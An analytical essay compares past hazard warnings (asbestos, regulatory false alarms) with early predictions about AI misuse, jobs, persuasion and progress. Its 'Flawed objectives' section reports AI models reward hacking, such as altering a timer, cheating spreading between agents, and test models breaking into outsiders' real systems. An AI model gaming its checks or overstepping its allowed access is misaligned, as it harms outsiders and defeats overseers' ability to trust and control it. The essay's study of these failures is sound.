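The official warnings about asbestos are even older. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The government did little for three decades. In 1930 its investigators reported lung scarring in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers, and the next year it introduced dust controls in parts of the industry, but asbestos use kept growing. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma can take 40 years to develop and still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. People predicted the lung injuries and mostly failed to act on them, but nobody in 1898 had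 predicted the cancers.

Asbestos is one of 14 cases in a book that the European Environment Agency published in 2001. The agency's second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke, DDT and others. Most of the cases in both books are harms that were missed despite early warnings. In the chapters on established health hazards, the agency found that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the businesses selling the harmful products had been slow to respond and sometimes obstructive.

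The European Environment Agency's editors and advisers selected these cases, and the agency says the project illustrates the damage that can result from misusing or neglecting the precautionary principle. Under that principle, governments may need to act against a serious suspected hazard before the science is settled. A collection of missed harms can show how officials overlook a good warning, but the agency did not choose the cases to measure how often warnings are right. Someone who read only about missed harms would naturally conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

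The 2001 book's editors knew about this gap. They invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The 2013 book included a chapter on false alarms.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, in which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) studied how often governments had regulated a risk that did not exist. They count a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the activity did not pose it. Bans, restrictions and warning labels count as measures, but a decision to do more research does not.

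They first searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. This gave them 88 cases, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They then compared each claim with the current science, relying on international expert panels where possible, then on national reviews, and on individual studies only if there were no reviews. They usually rejected a case if the experts disagreed.

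Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 cases with their verdicts.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm: people raised a fear, but no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk: critics ruled out one harm and ignored others | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
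| Trade-off: reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Several of the 88 cases also appear in earlier sections. Hansen and Tickner classify damage to the ozone layer as a real risk and engineered crops as undecided.

Two of the four accepted false alarms concern natural diseases. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and government scientists feared it would return the next winter. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic began, but other officials thought distributing it would then take too long. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

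About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped the campaign in December. By then officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew, and they may be right, although storing the vaccine instead would have avoided most of the harm.

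Southern corn leaf blight, a fungus, destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop in 1970. The government expected the same loss in 1971 and encouraged farmers to plant more maize. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

The other two concern technologies. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin, because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it did so through a process that does not seem to occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. American regulators approved the use of radiation to preserve canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization (WHO) concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe to eat.

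### Counting the cases again

Four cases out of 88 is about 5 per cent. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. But the share rises quickly if "false alarm" is defined more loosely.

| Which verdicts count as false alarms | Cases | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those Hansen and Tickner accepted | 4 | 5% |
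| Also unregulated alarms | 15 | 17% |
| Also trade-offs and narrow definitions | 28 | 32% |
| Also half of the undecided cases | 44 | 50% |
| Everything except real risks | 60 | 68% |

Adding the unregulated alarms seems reasonable for judging predictions, because a prediction can be false whether or not a government acts on it. But not all 11 were false. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections, and Tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas, caused cancer in animals. Without these two, there are at most 13 false alarms, or 15 per cent.

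False alarms can do great harm even when regulators don't act on them, and a count of only regulators' mistakes leaves these cases out. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine, even though the government kept recommending it. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner note that vaccination rates were recovering by 2003, but many children had already missed their doses. In 2012 and 2013, doctors in and around Swansea, Wales, reported about 1,200 measles cases, many in that age group.

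The case for counting the other categories as false alarms is much weaker. Nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer, and regulators sensibly reduced that risk by limiting nitrites and requiring additives that block the reaction, without banning nitrites. Most of these cases were not false alarms, though a few were closer to it, such as the fear that computer screens harmed pregnancies.

The 32 undecided cases matter more than the accepted false alarms because there are eight times as many. Some have since become clearer. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues published a WHO-commissioned review of 63 studies of radio waves and cancer. They concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, and found no increase in risk among people who had used them for ten years or more. The fear now looks like a false alarm. The European Environment Agency had itself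 issued warnings about phones and head cancers in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

Mobile phones might still not meet Hansen and Tickner's test, because few governments restricted them over cancer. The sweetener cyclamate is a clearer candidate. The United States banned it from food in 1969 after an experiment on rats. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence did not show that cyclamate causes cancer by itself, but that the sweetener might promote cancer from other causes. Many countries allow it.

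Other undecided cases turned out to involve real risks. Hansen and Tickner list as undecided whether mad cow disease causes a fatal brain disease in people. Scientists now accept that it does, and the brain disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The agency's 2001 book had already included mad cow disease among its missed harms. Their table also lists the health effects of Teflon as undecided, and in 2023 WHO's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans. We therefore can't assume that most undecided cases will prove false.

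### The critics' case

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *But Is It True?* (1995) that many well-known environmental scares had little scientific support. He thought people became safer mainly by trying new things and correcting their mistakes, so a society that demanded proof of safety in advance would give up many improvements to health. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the precautionary principle because regulation creates risks too, so a strict version would forbid both acting and not acting. In practice, he thought, people would take precautions against vivid dangers and neglect the less obvious harm those precautions cause.

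Wildavsky's examples have held up poorly. In their table, Hansen and Tickner cite him for seven cases, including acid rain and global warming. They classed five as real risks, one as a trade-off and one as undecided. Even if some of these verdicts are wrong, his scepticism about global warming is hard to defend today.

Sunstein's argument does not depend on a list of false alarms, because a precaution against a real hazard can still do more harm than good, as when fear of nuclear accidents leads a country to burn more coal. Hansen and Tickner classify some such cases as trade-offs rather than false alarms. That is consistent with their definition, but it means that readers can learn little from their total about how often precautions make people worse off.

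Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes Hansen and colleagues' attempt to count false alarms but says they called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. He says, for example, that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Judging risks this way could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms.

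Some of the table supports him. It lists the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk, although careful experiments have not consistently reproduced the symptoms people blame on it. It also lists homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of clogged arteries, but large trials found that lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. Hansen and Tickner also required high confidence before calling an alarm false but did not set the same threshold for calling a risk real.

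Hansen and Tickner concede that their judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They published their criteria so that others could repeat the work, and they argue that there are enough cases for the main finding to hold despite such disagreements. They also suggest that real risks appear on lists of false alarms because some companies have hired experts to dispute any evidence against their products. The history of leaded petrol makes this explanation plausible, but it does not address Cox's complaint about how Hansen and Tickner judged individual cases.

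Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms cost relatively little, because they encourage research and innovation and regulators can correct them quickly. The swine flu campaign, for example, led to a national system for tracking disease. But the saccharin label lasted more than 20 years, and Hansen and Tickner cannot know what researchers would otherwise have achieved with the same money.

A more basic problem is that Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had called false alarms, so their result mainly shows how reliable the critics' lists were. Estimating how often warnings are false would require a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out.

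Even an accurate count of false alarms in past regulation would not show what would happen if governments became more cautious. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that regulators act slowly and try hard to avoid false alarms, which would keep the number of false alarms low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspected hazards are real. Regulators who wait for strong evidence might restrict 40 of the real hazards and 4 harmless products. If they acted on weaker evidence, they might restrict 90 of the real hazards but also 200 harmless products. That could still be the better policy if the missed hazards were as damaging as leaded petrol and the mistaken restrictions were no more burdensome than a warning label on saccharin.

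## Early predictions about AI

Most checkable predictions about AI are less than ten years old, so some of the verdicts here may change. Scientists, by comparison, had decades to find out whether saccharin was dangerous. So far, forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI systems would improve and to overestimate how quickly those systems would change elections and jobs.

### Attacks and fraud

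In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, companies and advocacy groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It covered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. The researchers expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could attack more targets, and to make some new attacks possible. They also thought attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

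Their wording makes these predictions hard to score. They wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and their warnings applied only if people failed to develop adequate defences. If an attack never came, they could say either that they had not forecast it or that the defences had worked. Still, several scenarios are specific enough to check.

The predictions about fraud have held up best. Spear phishing, or sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person, took skilled labour in 2018, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do much of that work. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 people. About 54 per cent of recipients clicked the link in messages that AI had researched and written, the same share as for messages by human experts. The share for generic messages was 12 per cent.

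The 2018 report also warned of cloned voices, and suggested that chatbots might "eventually" pose as a real person in a video chat. In 2019 criminals imitated an executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake. The second fraud came a year after the five-year period ended, but the report had not said when chatbots might be able to pose as people on video.

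In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, although 62 per cent of those surveyed at a security conference expected one within a year. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The warning that attackers would use AI therefore counts as correct. The prediction that attacks would be harder to trace is hard to score, because investigators know least about the attacks they never traced.

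The scenarios about physical attacks came true more slowly, if at all. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot carrying a bomb to a government minister, and one person attacking with many autonomous drones. By early 2023 armed groups were using many cheap drones but mostly steered them by hand.

The 2018 report's list of scenarios includes faked videos of state leaders but no sexual images, so it missed the most common harm from faked video. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted about 14,700 AI-altered videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. Such videos had begun to circulate a few months before the report came out, so its writers had some chance of noticing the harm.

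### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI acted on a similar fear by releasing only the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company withheld the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

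The precaution could explain why there was no misuse before November. But after November the full model was free to download, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. The fear about this model was therefore a false alarm, for the same reason as the fears about ordinary recombinant DNA work.

OpenAI's fear was better founded for later models. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 1,200 sites publishing mostly AI-written news with little human oversight. OpenAI had foreseen a real kind of misuse but expected it from a model too weak to help much with it.

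This false alarm did little harm, since the delay lasted only nine months. It started an argument about whether staged release was worthwhile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says some people still recommend the method, but it also describes a practical problem. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

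### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held elections in 2024, and many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to mislead voters. In January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, partly because of AI. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024) repeated the ranking in August, after India's election. Raina led an Indian unit that checked suspected fakes for the public.

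Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, later examined all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his voice to speak to voters. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant only to improve their material.

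Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that none of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Before the New Hampshire primary, for instance, voters received a recorded call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. A human impersonator could have made the same recording. In a separate American count, "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-made ones, and in Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common.

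These counts are incomplete. A database of known fakes leaves out those that nobody detected, and another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan also had a stake in the result, because they had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation. But it would take a great many missing cases to reverse their conclusion, and the comparison with cheap fakes does not depend on their judgement.

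Precautions probably don't explain much of the outcome either. American regulators acted against AI voices in automated calls, and Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the election. But people who wanted to deceive voters could still use ordinary editing software, and did. Kapoor and Narayanan think the hard part is getting people to see and believe a false story, and that AI does little to change this. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political consultants, influencers and others who make propaganda, found that many of them made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter a candidate, because deception risked legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

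The prediction that AI fakes would seriously disrupt the 2024 elections overestimated the harm. But it covered only one year, and chatbots that argue with voters are a different technology from faked videos.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that AI could automate persuasion and might exceed human ability at particular tasks. Researchers have since tested both ideas. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, revised November) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

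| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

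AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage is real online but would presumably be smaller in door-to-door conversations, where no one can deliver that much information so quickly.

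Campaigns don't usually have an elite debater for every voter, so it is also useful to compare AI with advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that the leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

In these experiments, researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant. After four weeks, they instructed some copies of it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified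 assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The covert assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had been in a conversation that mentioned the policy, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page for every group. By the end, 60 per cent had. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect. If the entire effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from that 60 per cent, it would average about 0.057 among them (0.034 / 0.6), only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.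 The assistant also had to mention the policy only in passing, and at most once in a session.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This conclusion is reasonable for covert persuasion by ordinary assistants, but it leaves out people who seek political advice from a chatbot or argue with an automated account on social media. Even a 1-point shift could also decide a close election, if it were real and applied to votes for candidates. The prediction that AI would become highly persuasive has come true, but it remains unclear how much this will change politics.

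### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten years, which have now passed.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in the decade since Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training them, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Herpfer as saying there is a "huge shortage". Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Some accounts overstate the case against Hinton's prediction. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones,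 2026) contrasts his remark with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians around San Francisco, but technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about a task from his advice about a profession. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and on that task he was at least partly right. Mousa points out in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a model released in 2017 could already detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

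Better evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

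| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and it did. Earlier results had shown that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, though a radiologist still read every scan. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it can't show that AI alone does better than radiologists.

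Hinton's advice failed because radiologists do much more than read images, and because demand grew. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes only about a third of their time. Faster and cheaper imaging encouraged doctors to order more scans, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. OTA's staff had described both effects for office computers in 1985.

If medical schools had followed the advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage of radiologists would be worse. Most did not, and American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. But the trainee doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

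Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked unusually easy to automate, so if they are thriving, other workers should feel safer. But the comparison leaves out some protection that radiologists have and most workers, such as translators and junior programmers, lack. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the main American public insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and that it is unclear who would be liable if AI missed a disease.

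### The estimate of 47 per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability of at least 70 per cent. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needed, and applied it to 702 occupations.

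Journalists often reported that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had said only that computers might be able to do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", and they did not estimate how many employers would automate them. American payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to more than 155 million in 2025. This growth contradicts what journalists reported but not the original claim, because the two decades do not end until 2033.

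Other researchers objected to treating each occupation as a single unit. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers said they did, and estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Hinton's remark about radiologists had the same weakness as the higher estimate, since a job can survive when computers take over one of its tasks.

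Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has proved less accurate than their estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. They gave applications software developers a 4 per cent chance of automation and writers about the same, because they expected creative work to be difficult for computers. Both occupations are now among the most exposed to AI.

The best current American evidence concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no similar gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025.

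The 19 per cent gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in others, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that AI has destroyed. For example, the gap would be 19 per cent if employment fell by 10 per cent in the exposed occupations and rose by 11 per cent in the others (0.90 / 1.11 = 0.81). Some of the gap could come from young people choosing different work. Critics also suspect that other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, explain part of it, although that explanation becomes less convincing as the gap keeps growing.

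The French evidence is similar but weaker. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. In another Banque de France study, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and that firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury cautions that studies can't yet determine the total effect and that some companies blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

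Newer predictions are bolder and have shorter deadlines. In 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He has since put more weight on how AI may change and expand work. The evidence so far fits both the start of such a decline and a much smaller change.

### Flawed objectives

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper predicted how AI systems themselves might go wrong, whereas most of the predictions about misuse and work concern what people would do with AI. One problem it described was reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess could earn its reward by switching off its camera.

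Amodei and his colleagues thought this would become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex. The basic prediction was fairly easy, since they could already cite several examples from simple programs. Predicting that it would persist in much more capable systems was bolder, because one might have expected better systems to understand what their designers wanted.

The prediction that AI systems would exploit flaws in how they are scored has been right so far. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster but altered the timer instead. The rate was below 1 per cent on a different set of tasks, so how often this happens depends heavily on the test.

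Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) suggests that reward hacking can also spread between AI agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

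The 2016 paper dealt mainly with single systems, so its warning did not really cover cheating that passes from one agent to another. Vaid's figures come from situations designed to reveal the effect, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models that Anthropic was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

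These incidents fit two other problems in the 2016 paper better than they fit reward hacking: systems that cause damage as a side effect of pursuing a goal, and systems that behave badly when conditions differ from those they were prepared for. Reward hacking fits less well because the models were trying to do roughly what their testers had asked. The incidents also would not have happened without Anthropic's own mistake. Anthropic assessed its own models, so an outside investigation would be stronger evidence about why they behaved as they did.

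Overall, *Concrete Problems* correctly warned about the kinds of failure to expect. It gave no rates or dates, so its warning can't be checked against how often those failures have occurred.

### The pace of progress

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

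By the 2010s researchers had become more cautious. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, they gave AI an even chance of writing better high-school essays than people by 2026. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above students' without knowing who had written them. The surveyed researchers' estimate for translation, about 2024, was much closer.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more careful test. Its organisers, who included Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

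Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The forecasters also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests.

| What happened | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
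|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The four outcomes all stem from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so it is fairer to count them as one large error than as four. If they were independent, the specialists' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000.

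The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their errors about AI therefore need a more specific explanation than a general tendency to underestimate technology.

Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, which fits the older finding that trend forecasts are hard to improve on. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not show that the rule would have predicted the jump in AI.

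AI systems have since solved much harder problems than those in the olympiad. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The best score had been about 5 per cent in July 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

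In the tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either side's view. Later scoring showed that the specialists were less wrong about AI progress, but this did not settle the dispute, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

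### The predictions by type

In this table, "too high" means that the prediction overstated the effect or expected it too soon, and "too low" means the reverse.

| Type | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI will make personalised fraud and impersonation cheaper (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Criminals use cloned voices and faces, and AI-written phishing works as well as experts' | About right |
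| Misuse | Small groups could attack with autonomous robots or drone swarms within about five years (same report) | Attackers used many drones but mostly steered them by hand | Too high |
| Misuse | People may use GPT-2 for fake news and abuse on a large scale (OpenAI, 2019) | Little known misuse of GPT-2, though later models produced many fake news sites | Too high |
| Misuse | AI fakes will seriously disrupt elections (many commentators, 2024) | Half of the known cases were not deceptive, and cheap fakes were more common | Too high |
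| Misuse | AI could automate political persuasion (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | AI beats expert persuaders in text, but its effect on elections is unclear | About right on ability, unresolved on effect |
| Work | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five or ten years (Hinton, 2016) | AI is better at some image tasks and improves screening, but radiologists still read the scans | Too high for five years, unresolved for ten |
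| Work | There is no need to train more radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | About 10 per cent more radiologists, and a shortage | Too high |
| Work | Computers could do 47 per cent of American jobs by about 2033 (Frey and Osborne, 2013) | No widespread job losses, but a growing gap for young workers | Unresolved |
| Work | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years (Amodei, 2025) | Four years remain | Unresolved |
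| Unintended behaviour | AI systems will exploit flawed objectives (*Concrete Problems*, 2016) | Leading models do so, and the behaviour can spread between agents | About right |
| Speed | A computer will be chess champion by 1967 (Simon, 1957) | It happened in 1997 | Too high |
| Speed | Even chance of AI writing better school essays by 2026 (Grace's survey, 2016) | Teachers preferred AI essays in 2023 | Too low |
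| Speed | 2.3 to 8.6 per cent chance of olympiad gold by July 2025 (tournament, 2022) | Two companies' systems reached gold standard | Too low |
| Long-term risk | 0.38 to 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 (tournament, 2022) | Nobody can check this yet | Unresolved |

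## What the cases share and where they differ

The older cases are more useful for showing how long people take to correct a mistake, because most predictions about AI are too recent. In the table below, the time to correction runs from the prediction to the main change of course, or from the discovery of the harm if nobody predicted it.

| Prediction | What happened | Outcome | Time to correction | Could people reverse the harm? |
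|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust injures workers (1898) | Lung scarring, and cancers nobody had predicted | Missed harm: partly foreseen, mostly ignored | 101 years to Britain's full ban | No |
| Leaded petrol will slowly poison the public (1925) | Lower IQ across whole populations | Missed harm: foreseen but ignored | About 50 years to American limits, 96 to the end of sales for cars worldwide | Blood lead fell, but lost IQ did not return |
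| Supersonic airliners will thin the ozone layer (1971) | The fleet never flew | Unknown | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| CFCs will thin the ozone layer worldwide (1974) | Most of the loss did not occur | Averted harm | 13 years to the treaty | Yes, over many decades |
| No prediction of an Antarctic ozone hole | Spring ozone fell by about a third by 1984 | Missed harm: not foreseen | 2 years from discovery to the treaty | Yes, by about 2066 |
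| Altered gut bacteria might spread disease (1974) | No outbreaks | False alarm for ordinary work | 5 to 6 years | Delayed research could resume |
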